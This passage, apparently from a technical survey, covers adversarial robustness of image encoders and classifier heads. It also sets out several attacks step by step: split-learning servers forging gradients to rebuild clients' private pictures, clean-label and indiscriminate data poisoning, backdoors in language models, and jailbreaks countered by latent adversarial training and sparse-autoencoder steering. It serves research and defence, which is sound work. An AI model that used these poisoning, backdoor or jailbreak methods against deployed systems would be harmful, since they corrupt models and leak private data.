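*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) puts the loss of clean performance from methods such as TeCoA and FARE at about 20%. Several groups have tried to reduce this loss. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) keep text in the training objective but improve on TeCoA's fixed captions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on web images and penalises large shifts in the representation, and reports that this preserves zero-shot ability, although the same kind of penalty had shown no benefit in an earlier method. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports average gains over FARE of 2.5% in clean accuracy and 6.4% in robustness, but at a budget of only 1/255.

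Much larger gains have come from adversarial training from the start. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested an encoder the same size as CLIP's that was adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of pictures and captions. With this encoder, LLaVA's average captioning score was 96.1 on clean pictures and 41.6 under a strong attack at 8/255. With FARE the scores were 87.6 and 13.0, and with the original CLIP they were 100.3 and 1.1. The drop in score on clean pictures therefore seems to depend heavily on how much adversarial training the encoder gets, and on what data.

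Malik and colleagues blame FARE's weaker result on its requirement that h stay close to CLIP's original output. Their comparison can't establish this, because the better encoder was also trained on far more data. They also tested an encoder that was adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, without the requirement, and it scored only 7.3 under the same attack, below FARE. That encoder was smaller and wasn't trained on captions, so this test can't isolate the requirement's effect either, but dropping the requirement was clearly not enough to outperform FARE.

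### What a new head inherits

Nern and colleagues measured how much robustness a model inherits from its extractor. They used two public extractors that had been adversarially trained, one on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the other on ImageNet. They adapted both to three new tasks, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (six kinds of scenery), using only ordinary images. They tried linear probing, which trains only a new linear head on the frozen extractor, fine-tuning, which also updates the extractor, and probing followed by fine-tuning. The table gives percentage accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

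| Extractor | New task | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2 (70.9) | 3.9 (94.2) | 1.4 (93.9) |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2 (84.0) | 40.0 (95.1) | 36.0 (95.0) |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 56.8 (78.5) | 7.5 (90.1) | 27.1 (89.2) |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.8 (92.4) | 38.4 (98.6) | 44.5 (98.5) |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 (87.2) | 63.5 (95.7) | 73.9 (95.6) |
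| ImageNet | Intel Image | 85.3 (91.2) | 85.8 (93.9) | 85.9 (93.9) |

The attack budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 extractor but only 1/255 for the ImageNet extractor, so the table doesn't show which extractor is better. Methods within the same row can still be compared.

With the CIFAR-100 extractor, linear probing kept the most robustness on every task but had the lowest clean accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes for correct answers on unaltered images, so nothing in it keeps h stable. The adversarial sensitivity score is the average of the largest shifts in h that the attack could find. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.98 with linear probing and 8.93 with fine-tuning.

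The order reversed with the ImageNet extractor on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Its sensitivity score was 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on Intel Image, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. The extractor had learned to be stable only on large photographs, so a head trained on a frozen copy gained little robustness on these pictures. Fine-tuning adapted the extractor to them and lowered the scores to 12.6 and 9.0. Probing before fine-tuning lowered them further, to 9.8 and 5.1.

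Part of the collapse comes from resizing. Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 256 pixels wide for this extractor, which turns each pixel into roughly an 8 × 8 block. They chose the smaller budget for this reason. When they enlarged the pictures only to 128 pixels, robust accuracy with linear probing was 57% instead of 16%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. They appear to have attacked the enlarged pictures, which would let the attacker change the 64 pixels of a block separately, although a user who can submit only the small file can't do this.

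Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, also moved robust ImageNet extractors to CIFAR-10, but they tested them at a budget of 8/255, put the resizing inside the model and attacked the original picture. After ordinary training, a Swin transformer kept 21.9% robust accuracy with linear probing and 0.9% with full fine-tuning, and a standard vision transformer kept 19.9% and 9.6%. The reversal did not appear. The study differs from that of Nern and colleagues in its networks, budget and point of attack, so it isn't clear which difference matters. The advantage of fine-tuning may be confined to small budgets and heavily enlarged pictures, but in both studies ordinary fine-tuning reduced robustness.

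### What the sensitivity score can predict

The sensitivity score can be computed without labels or a head. Before hiring anyone to label photographs, the marketplace could compute it on a few hundred of its own pictures and some from the encoder's training collection. If both scores are similarly low, linear probing should inherit much of the encoder's robustness. Nern and colleagues found the same pattern when they degraded CIFAR-100 pictures. Strong zoom blur raised the score from 0.84 to 1.20, and the robust accuracy of a new linear head fell from 46.8% to 35.5%.

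The score has no absolute meaning. If a developer multiplies every number in h by ten and divides the head's weights by ten, the pipeline behaves as before, but the score is ten times higher. The score is therefore useful only for comparing sets of pictures, or versions of one extractor, at the same attack budget.

Even then, the score can mislead. When Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images less, robust accuracy more than tripled, but the score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. This is probably because the score measures the largest shift in h, whether or not the head responds to that direction.

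A score computed before fine-tuning is also of little use for judging the resulting model, because fine-tuning changes f. Recomputing the score afterwards is more informative. In five of the six rows above, the method with the lowest final score had the highest robust accuracy, and in the sixth the methods were within a point of each other.

### Robustness from pretraining and from fine-tuning

A company can also use adversarial training when it adapts the extractor to its own task. Hua and colleagues tried to separate the robustness a model inherits from the robustness it gains this way. They counted robust accuracy after ordinary training on the new task as inherited, and any further increase from adversarial training as gained. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 for the Swin extractor on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech256, a collection of larger photographs.

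| New task | Method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | Linear probing | 47.1% | 54.5% |
| Caltech256 | Full fine-tuning | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 21.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Full fine-tuning | 0.9% | 59.1% |

By this measure, full fine-tuning on Caltech256 gained over 99% of its robustness from adversarial training on the new task, while linear probing gained about 13%. The 99% figure understates the benefit of starting with a robust extractor. When Hua and colleagues ran the same adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary ImageNet extractor, robustness reached only 34.8%, so the robust extractor added 14 points rather than the 0.2 given by the subtraction. Ordinary fine-tuning destroys robustness that adversarial fine-tuning would have kept, so the difference between them includes preserved robustness as well as new robustness.

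Inherited robustness also depends on the budget used in pretraining, which was 4/255. On the dog-breed dataset Stanford Dogs, adversarial linear probing had 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, versus 42.5% for adversarial full fine-tuning. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 30.9%, lower than that of several methods that train small additions inside the extractor.

Hua and colleagues combine the two sources. They train the linear head adversarially on the frozen extractor, then start adversarial fine-tuning from that head instead of a random one. For full fine-tuning, this raised average robust accuracy over five tasks from 40.0% to 46.3%, and clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.0%. Two-thirds of the robustness gain came from Stanford Dogs, where the linear head alone had identical AutoAttack results, so the later fine-tuning seems to have changed almost nothing on that task. On the other four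 tasks, the robustness gains ranged from 0.5 to 6.3 points.

They also suggest choosing between the methods by comparing the clean accuracy of their ordinary versions. If ordinary linear probing comes close to ordinary full fine-tuning, adversarial linear probing tends to match or beat adversarial full fine-tuning in robustness. The correlation was 0.90, but they paired the same 51 models with one another repeatedly, so the evidence is weaker than the number of points on their plot suggests.

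Malik and colleagues' results from 2026 support keeping a robust encoder frozen. Starting from the web-scale encoder, they adversarially trained LLaVA's projection and language model. Under the strong attack, the captioning score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. When they also updated the encoder, the captioning score was only 35.1.

### Defences at the head

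The bound on the rise in loss grows with the length of the head's longest row of weights, which suggests keeping the weights small. Nern and colleagues tested this by penalising large weights during linear probing. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 extractor, the longest row shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. With the ImageNet extractor, the rise fell from 4.14 to 3.57 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.4 to 7.3 on Fashion-MNIST, and stayed at 0.14 on Intel Image.

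Even the larger reductions may not have prevented many errors. Halving every weight and constant in a linear head halves the gaps between the scores, which makes the loss respond less to an attack. But it doesn't change any prediction, on either clean or attacked inputs. Nern and colleagues report losses but not robust accuracies for the penalised heads, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes only from this change of scale.

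A better target is the distance from h to the boundary, m_j / ‖W_y − W_j‖, which doesn't change when the weights shrink together. Where the classes allow it, the head should also rely on directions in which attacks can't move h far. In the small pipeline, swapping the head's two weights made the end-to-end attack almost three times as damaging without changing the length of w.

Adversarial linear probing finds such directions from examples, because the head trains on images whose representations have already shifted. Across the two extractors and two tasks that Hua and colleagues compared in detail, it raised robust accuracy by 7 to 16 points over ordinary linear probing and lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

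A head can also decline to answer when h is close to the boundary and send the photograph to a person. Suppose the head in the small pipeline answers only when the margin is larger than 1 in either direction. The end-to-end attack lowers the margin from 1.2 to −0.21, so the head now declines instead of giving a wrong answer. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker has to start from a margin below 0.41, and the head would have declined or misclassified all such inputs without the attack.

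A stricter rule is to answer only when the condition on single predictions holds for the photograph received. If an attacker turns x into x′, then x is also within the budget of x′, so the condition guarantees the same answer for both. An attack can then force a review but can't change an answer. The guarantee requires a true upper limit on the shift in h, which PGD can't provide.

It would also decline most inputs. With linear probing on the CIFAR-100 extractor, the condition held for 13.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures, so people would have to review the other 87%. Sellers could lengthen the review queue by altering more photographs, which would be an attack on availability instead of integrity.

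Letting the head decline to answer when two classes score nearly the same helps much less when the extractor is sensitive. For the ImageNet extractor with a linear head on Fashion-MNIST, the average cross-entropy under attack was 9.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.006% for the correct class. The attack had moved most of these pictures far past the decision boundary, so the head would still answer and get them wrong.

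### What no head can repair

If allowed changes can give a prohibited item and a permitted item the same representation, every head will give both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Training the head on attacked pictures can't help, because the head has no information to tell the two items apart.

Two sets of results suggest that ordinary extractors come close to this situation. When Hua and colleagues used adversarial linear probing on extractors without robust pretraining, including CLIP, robust accuracy at 8/255 never exceeded 1.7% on CIFAR-10 or Caltech256. A more powerful head than a linear one might have done better. Malik and colleagues tried adversarial training on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, where everything after the encoder is in effect a head with about seven billion parameters. The average captioning score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and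 the score under the strong attack was zero.

A head also cannot recover details that a robust extractor has discarded. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on the encoder whose adversarial training had used only ImageNet, its accuracy on questions about text in clean pictures was 9.8%, compared with 42.9% with CLIP and 39.0% with the web-scale robust encoder. A marketplace that needs to read product labels would have to check for this loss before choosing an encoder, since training on its own photographs could not recover the text while the encoder stayed frozen.

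## Changing the representation directly

A robust extractor f doesn't protect against an attacker who can change h after f computes it. People don't look at h, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change small unless the receiving program checks for large changes.

### Who can write to h

In split inference, f and g run on different machines, so the first machine has to send h to the second. Suppose the marketplace saves computing costs by putting the encoder in its phone app. The app uploads the photograph for buyers to see and the 768 numbers for the classifier. Anyone who controls a machine along the route could replace the numbers, and so could the seller, who controls the phone. The seller could photograph a prohibited item and send the representation of a teapot, without needing an adversarial example.

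An authenticated link stops the outsider. The app computes a short tag from the numbers and a secret key, and the server recomputes it. Someone who changes the numbers in transit can't produce a matching tag without the key. The tag should also cover the photograph and a counter, or an attacker could replay an old representation along with its valid tag. Tags can protect stored representations too, if the people who can write to the database don't have the key.

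None of this stops the seller, because the app will tag whatever numbers the seller gives it. The marketplace has to check the numbers by running the encoder on the uploaded photograph. If it does this for a random 1% of uploads, it has an 18% chance of catching a seller who forges twenty uploads in a day. The check has to tolerate small rounding differences between phones and servers, but the tolerance should be much smaller than the usual distance from h to the decision boundary.

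Hardware faults can also change h. On some memory chips, rapid repeated access to one row can flip bits in a neighbouring row. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit changes it by less than one ten-millionth. A range check would catch the large change, and error-correcting memory repairs most single flips. An attacker with this much control would often do better to flip a bit in a stored weight, which affects every later input.

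A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can change h at any layer and for every word. This adds little to what they could do anyway. If g is linear, then

W(h + e) + b = Wh + (b + We),

so adding the same e to every representation is the same as editing the constants b. Casper and colleagues likewise describe latent-space attacks by someone with full access as simply a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

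### A server that steers the client's extractor

In split learning, the parties divide the network during training as well. Hospitals might use it to train a joint model without sharing patients' scans. Each hospital, or client, runs the first layers f on its own scans and sends the output h to a server, which runs the remaining layers g. The server computes the loss, updates g, and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The client then uses this gradient to update f.

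If v is the vector that the server returns, the client's update is

θ ← θ − η (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ v,

where θ holds the parameters of f and η is the learning rate. An honest server sends v = ∇ₕL, but the client has no way to tell which loss v came from. For example, take a client with f(x) = ax, a = 1 and a private input x = 2, so that h = 2. A server that wants h to be 5 returns v = 2 − 5 = −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the client changes a to 1 + 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 1.6, and h becomes 3.2. After the next round h is 3.92, and it continues towards 5. The server has steered f without seeing either a or x.

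Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, used this control to recover the clients' private pictures. Their attacker knows neither the architecture of f nor the task, but has public pictures of a similar kind, such as other faces. The server trains three networks of its own:

- A pilot network turns public pictures into representations of the same size as h.
- An inverse network learns to turn the pilot's representations back into pictures.
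- A discriminator D learns to tell the pilot's representations from the client's, giving a high score to the pilot's.

The server returns the gradient of log(1 − D(h)) instead of the gradient an honest server would return. The client's updates lower this quantity, which makes D more likely to classify its representations as the pilot's. Once the two are hard to tell apart, the server applies the inverse network to h and gets an approximation of the private picture. D compares only the two collections of representations, so in principle f could match the pilot's overall distribution while assigning the wrong representation to each picture. But in the experiments, the reconstructions closely resembled the originals.

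The attack needed about 1,000 rounds for simple pictures, such as handwritten digits, and about 3,000 for photographs of celebrities. Giving the client more layers slowed the attack but hardly affected the quality of the final reconstructions. The server's public pictures didn't have to match the client's closely. A server with only celebrity photographs reconstructed faces from a much more varied collection, including infants, who were missing from its own data. A version that inferred only the sex of the person in each photograph was over 90% accurate and needed fewer rounds.

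In one proposed defence, the client adds its own loss term that penalises statistical dependence between x and h. Pasquini and colleagues found that this stopped the attack only when the penalty was so heavy that the network couldn't learn any task. Even then, the server could cancel the penalty by multiplying its own loss by 25. Clients could cap the size of the gradients they accept, but this would also weaken training with an honest server.

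Authenticating the link doesn't help, because the forged gradient comes from the server itself. Clients also struggle to test whether the model is learning the agreed task, since they hold only part of the model. In a variant where clients keep their labels and compute the loss themselves, the server can train a separate network just to send them convincing outputs. *SplitOut* (2023) proposes outlier detection, which looks for data unlike the rest. All the attacks it covers make the client's representations match those of a network the server controls, so they may leave similar signs. A server that knew about the detector might mix forged gradients with honest ones, which would make the forged ones harder to detect.

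A client can also cheat in the same variant. It multiplies its gradient by 0.00001 before sending it, so that the server's layers barely change in that round, and multiplies the reply by 100,000. The client can then use the joint model to train an image generator. Pasquini and colleagues showed, with ten honest clients and one dishonest one, that the generator could produce typical examples of a class that only the other clients held. The server can't easily detect this, because examples that the model already classifies confidently also produce small gradients.

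### Attacking h during training

Developers can also change h on purpose to make a model more robust. In latent adversarial training, they solve

minimise the average of max L(g(f(x) + e), y) over ‖e‖ ≤ r.

The inner problem is the direct objective. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a layer. Everything up to it is f, and everything after it is g.
2. Run a batch of training examples through f to get h.
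3. Use PGD to find the change e, no longer than r, that raises the loss most. This requires gradients only through g, which makes it cheaper than attacking the input.
4. Add e to h and update the parameters of both f and g to lower the resulting loss.

With two classes and a linear head, the worst e lowers the margin by r‖w‖, so the method trains the model as if every margin were smaller by that amount. In the small pipeline, with r = 0.5, it treats a margin of 2 as 0.97, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.32. Training can reduce this loss by moving h further from the boundary, even for examples the model already classifies correctly.

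In Casper and colleagues' threat model, no attacker can change h. They use the method to prevent failures triggered by inputs the developer doesn't know, as with a backdoor or a new kind of attack. The developer can't train on those inputs, but changing h may set off the same faulty computation.

### What the experiments found

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each model, then trained it further on clean data with adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random changes to h. They used several budgets and saved many versions. To compare the methods, they plotted each version's performance on clean data against its robustness, kept the versions that no other version beat on both, and measured the area under the resulting curve.

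The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-50 and 18 kinds of attack that hadn't appeared in training. Latent adversarial training improved the area 68% more than adversarial training did, both for these attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch, and 1.5% more for backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the picture. These gains are relative, so if adversarial training had improved the area by 10 units, a 68% greater improvement would be 16.8 units. The percentages don't show how many more pictures the model would classify correctly. Most of the models produced by adversarial training were less robust to the new attacks than the model they started from.

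The chosen layer came just before the network averaged its features and applied a linear layer, so the part under attack was close to the linear case above. Much of the benefit may therefore come from larger margins.

For text classification, the model had to recognise descriptions of people being injured, and the tests included misleading passages written by people. The gains were about 1% for both these passages and the backdoors. However, both methods changed representations rather than text. Adversarial training here altered the numbers that stand for words at the model's input, while latent adversarial training altered the representations at the third of 24 layers. The small difference therefore doesn't show how either method compares with training on real adversarial text.

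The results for the language model Llama-2-7b-chat were mixed. The experiments used two datasets, each with the same eight backdoors. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better on one dataset, and adversarial training worked better on the other. With some settings, each method made a backdoor stronger. Random changes to h did too, so the effect doesn't require an adversary. It might come from further training on clean data, but the study didn't test that training without any perturbation.

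The choice of versions and layers also makes the headline results look better. The area under the curve uses the versions from many runs that did best on the held-out attacks, but a developer has to pick one version without knowing the future attacks. Casper and colleagues also chose layers partly for their robustness. Their published comparison of layers for text uses the same kind of human-written attacks as the main test, so these attacks weren't completely unforeseen.

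### Training on states that no input produces

Many of the changes that training finds probably produce representations that no input can reach. One objection is that training on these is wasted, since they will never occur. Casper and colleagues see training on them as the source of the method's potential, because the developer doesn't know which reachable states will cause trouble and so has to cover a larger set. That larger set may still leave out the dangerous state. If a backdoor trigger moves h by 5 and training allows changes of up to 2, the model has never trained on anything like the triggered state.

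In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), Kumari, Singh and colleagues based the budget on how much real inputs changed the chosen layer. For each ordinary adversarial example, they found the largest change in any single number in that layer, then made the budget proportional to the average of these changes. This gives e a realistic size but doesn't restrict its direction, so many of the resulting states may still be unreachable.

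The experiments started from adversarially trained networks, which were then trained for a few more passes over the data. The table shows accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on the input, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | More adversarial training | Random noise in h | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2% (87.3%) | 46.4% (87.3%) | 53.0% (87.8%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.2% (60.4%) | 21.9% (60.3%) | 26.4% (60.9%) |
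| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.5% (91.9%) | 54.0% (92.5%) | 60.0% (91.7%) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.0% (91.8%) | 17.3% (91.6%) | 20.1% (89.9%) |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 92.9% (98.4%) | 92.2% (98.3%) | 93.3% (98.4%) |

Training on these states, reachable or not, made the networks more robust to attacks that had to go through the input. Random noise had little effect, so the direction of the change mattered. Judging by the clean accuracies, little effort was wasted, except on Restricted ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 2 points. These figures are for the best-performing layer on each dataset, so a developer who chooses the layer in advance may see somewhat smaller gains.

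Kumari and colleagues also tested reachability more directly. They found a harmful change at an early layer, then searched for an input that would approximately produce it. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy to 47.5%, about the same as ten steps of PGD. Inputs can therefore approximately produce some harmful states, at least in early layers. The best results came from the first or second of the layers they sampled, so the experiment provides little evidence about deep layers.

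Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, offer another reason why reachability may not matter much. Their method takes one step at several layers together, with

e = η · sign(∇ₕL)

at each layer, where η is now the size of the step. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ∇ₕL · e. Multiplying each number in the gradient by its own sign gives its absolute value, so the rise is η times the sum of the absolute values. Training on h + e therefore penalises a steep loss around h, and this can help whether or not h + e itself ever occurs. The gradient with respect to the input is Jᵀ∇ₕL, so a smaller ∇ₕL also reduces the effect of small input changes, as long as J doesn't grow to compensate.

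Computing the input gradient already produces the gradients at the inner layers, so the method takes about as long as training with the fast gradient sign method. A model trained with the fast gradient sign method can suddenly lose its robustness partway through training, and Park and Lee report that their method avoids this more reliably.

### Choosing the layer and the budget

J can grow to compensate if the network makes h larger. If the head's weights shrink to match, the predictions stay the same, but a change to h of fixed length r does less damage. Training could therefore lower the loss without making the model safer. Normalisation inside the network limits this, and a developer can also set r as a fraction of the typical length of h, as Casper and colleagues did when they compared layers.

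There is no good general rule for choosing the layer. On CIFAR-10, Kumari and colleagues got better results at deeper layers, until the trend reversed near the output. Casper and colleagues used a late layer in their image network but got the best results from early layers in language models. The choice may not always matter much, because picking one of four layers at random at each step gave 53.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.8% for the best single layer. Replacing the limit on each number with a Euclidean limit also gave 53.5%.

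Casper and colleagues nevertheless found their method less predictable and harder to configure than adversarial training, because its results depended on the layer and they had no principled way to choose r.

### Targeted training and sparse features

The versions so far look for any change to h that raises the loss. A targeted version, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2025, looks for changes that make a language model comply with harmful requests. For each request x, the training data contains a harmless reply y and a harmful reply z. The objective is

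minimise over the parameters, max over e, L(g(f(x) + e), y) − L(g(f(x) + e), z).

The adversary makes the harmless reply less likely and the harmful one more likely, and training does the opposite. The developer needs to know which behaviour to prevent, but not which prompts would cause it.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) compares this method with defences that change h while the model is running. The paper's own defence, CC-Delta, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites h as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. CC-Delta compares the same harmful request with and without the surrounding text of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. It finds the features that the jailbreak shifts consistently, then moves them back by the average shift whenever the model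 runs.

The tests covered four open-weight models and 12 kinds of jailbreak. Safety is 100 for a model that gives no harmful help. Utility is the average of scores for knowledge, following instructions and fluency. The mild setting of CC-Delta is the safest one that lowers none of these three scores by more than 10 points, and the strong setting has no such limit. Each cell shows safety, then utility.

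| Model | No defence | Latent adversarial training | CC-Delta, mild | CC-Delta, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

Assogba and colleagues say that CC-Delta matches the safety of latent adversarial training on Llama with much better utility. The two settings in the table don't show this, so the claim depends on intermediate settings that appear only in their plots. On Qwen, latent adversarial training beats CC-Delta's mild setting on both scores. CC-Delta's clearest advantage is that an operator can adjust its strength without retraining the model.

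Latent adversarial training reduced utility by less than 2 points on Qwen but by 48 on Llama. Assogba and colleagues report one budget for h, a Euclidean length of 6, and don't mention adjusting it for each model. The same length can be a much larger change in one model than in another, so a better-chosen budget might have given quite different results.

The utility score also depends on fluency, which was measured on replies to harmful requests. This greatly lowers the score for circuit breakers, another defence in the comparison, which trains a model so that its representations of harmful content no longer resemble the original ones. On Qwen, circuit breakers raised safety to 86.2 and lowered knowledge and instruction-following by only 1 and 3 points, but fluency fell from 99.8 to 1.9. An operator may accept garbled answers to harmful requests, and the fluency score doesn't show whether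 ordinary answers were also garbled.

For fixed settings, CC-Delta is equivalent to adding a constant vector to h, so the autoencoder doesn't have to run for every token. Ordinary steering also adds one vector, so any advantage must come from the choice of vector. At the mild setting, CC-Delta reached a safety score of 70.4 on Qwen, compared with 57.3 for a steering method that works on h directly, but on Gemma 2 9B the two were almost equal. Both methods did much worse against an attack in which another language model keeps revising the request in response to the target's answers. Without a defence, the four models had safety scores of 17 to 22, and CC-Delta at the mild setting raised them only to 25 to 36.

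An operator who hosts the model can keep such a vector in place, but someone who has the weights can leave it out. Latent adversarial training is harder to undo because it changes the weights, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which pruning or a small amount of fine-tuning brought back behaviour that earlier training had suppressed.

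## Tampering with training data and model parameters

Latent adversarial training changes a model's weights to make it safer, but an attacker with access to the weights or the training data can change the weights to cause harm. The attacker may then never need to alter an input image. There are four main ways to tamper with the weights.

| Act | Who can do it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Poison the extractor's training data | Data suppliers, and anyone who can publish material that the laboratory collects | f, and so every system built on it |
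| Poison the head's training data | Data suppliers, insiders, users whose uploads become training data | g, in one system |
| Alter stored parameters | For f, the laboratory or anyone who republishes its model; for both parts, the host and insiders | Whichever part they alter |
| Ship a model file that runs hostile code | Anyone who can get the company to open the file | The computer that opens it, and whatever that computer can reach |

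Poisoned data and altered parameters make the model give wrong answers. A hostile file is ordinary malicious software packaged with a model, and the model's answers may still be correct.

Vassilev and colleagues describe real cases of poisoning. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Others submitted variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, until it misclassified the whole family. Both systems kept learning from data sent by outsiders. A marketplace that retrains its head on last month's uploads is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

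### A correctly labelled photograph that moves the boundary

The simplest way to poison a head is to add photographs with wrong labels, but a moderator who checks the labels would notice. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision, in which every label is correct. Suppose the seller wants to list one prohibited item, shown in photograph t. The seller takes a photograph b of a teapot and looks for a version x that solves

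minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term brings the altered picture's representation close to that of the prohibited photograph, and the second keeps the picture looking like the teapot. A moderator correctly labels the altered teapot "permitted", and it enters the training set. The old head would have rejected it, so training moves the decision boundary until the teapot is on the permitted side. The prohibited photograph isn't in the training set, so training doesn't penalize the head for misclassifying it, and it may end up on the permitted side too.

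The two representations don't have to match exactly. Write p for the altered teapot, w for the difference between the head's "permitted" and "prohibited" rows, and m for the margin by which the new head accepts p. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the margin for t is at least

m − ‖w‖ ‖f(p) − f(t)‖.

The head therefore accepts t whenever t is closer to the teapot than the teapot is to the boundary. With m = 1 and ‖w‖ = 2, any distance below 0.5 is enough.

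The seller eventually uploads the photograph t unaltered, so checking for altered photographs at that point won't detect the attack. However, the attack depends on knowing the encoder f and on f not changing. If the marketplace fine-tunes f on its own photographs, the new encoder may separate the teapot from the prohibited item.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by computing the poison on several extractors at once. Attackers can also use several poisoned photographs whose representations surround that of the target photograph, t. If t's representation is a weighted average of theirs, a linear head that accepts all the poisoned photographs must also accept t, because its margin at t is the same weighted average of its margins at the poisoned photographs.

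*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes comparing each training example's label with those of its neighbours in representation space. The altered teapot is labelled "permitted" but sits among prohibited items, so the check can flag it. The attacker can respond by adding more photographs. If the marketplace checks the ten nearest neighbours, seven poisoned photographs placed close together could evade detection, since the other six would form a majority of each one's neighbours.

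A robust extractor also makes collisions harder. If changes that a moderator would overlook can shift h by at most 2, a teapot that starts 10 away from the target can't get closer than 8.

### Lowering accuracy on everything

A competitor might want the marketplace's classifier to fail in general, not just on one item. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tested how easily an attacker can do this when f is frozen and only a linear head trains. The attacker knows the extractor, the training data and the training procedure, and can add images with correct labels but can't remove any. The attack has three stages:

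1. Take the head that clean training would produce and change its weights until accuracy falls sharply. Call the result ŵ.
2. Find poisoned representations that would make training end at ŵ.
3. Find images that produce those representations and still look normal.

For the second stage, the attacker makes the gradients from the two sets of data cancel:

gradient of the clean loss at ŵ + gradient of the poisoned loss at ŵ = 0.

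In a deep network, training may not end at a point where the gradient is zero. But the cross-entropy loss of a linear head is convex, so any point with zero gradient has the lowest possible loss.

Lu and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 images with two extractors, one trained on the CIFAR-10 images without labels and the other trained on ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the head lost when the attacker added 1,500 poisoned images to the 50,000 clean ones.

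| Attack | CIFAR-10 extractor (clean accuracy 89.7%) | ImageNet extractor (clean accuracy 93.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insert poisoned representations directly (stages 1 and 2) | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Cancel gradients using images, no limits | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Cancel gradients using images that must look normal | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Three stages, with a decoder for stage 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Three stages, with image optimisation for stage 3 | 6.3 | 21.5 |

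The decoder is a network trained to turn representations back into images. Image optimisation works better than the decoder. It resembles feature collision, with a poisoned representation from stage 2 as the target.

The first two stages work almost perfectly, but the attack fails at the third because few normal-looking images have the representations the attacker needs. The same obstacle separates direct attacks on h from attacks through the input. Without limits on pixel values, the poisoned images had values about 100 times as large as normal ones with the CIFAR-10 extractor and 290 times as large with the ImageNet extractor. An ordinary image file can't store such values, so a user who can only upload photographs couldn't carry out this version of the attack.

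Even the 21.5-point loss depends on images that a simple check would catch. About 12% of the 1,500 poisoned images had values outside the normal range, and removing them reduced the loss to 7.2 points. With as many poisoned images as clean ones, the gradient attack that had to produce normal-looking images still caused a loss of only 14 to 17 points.

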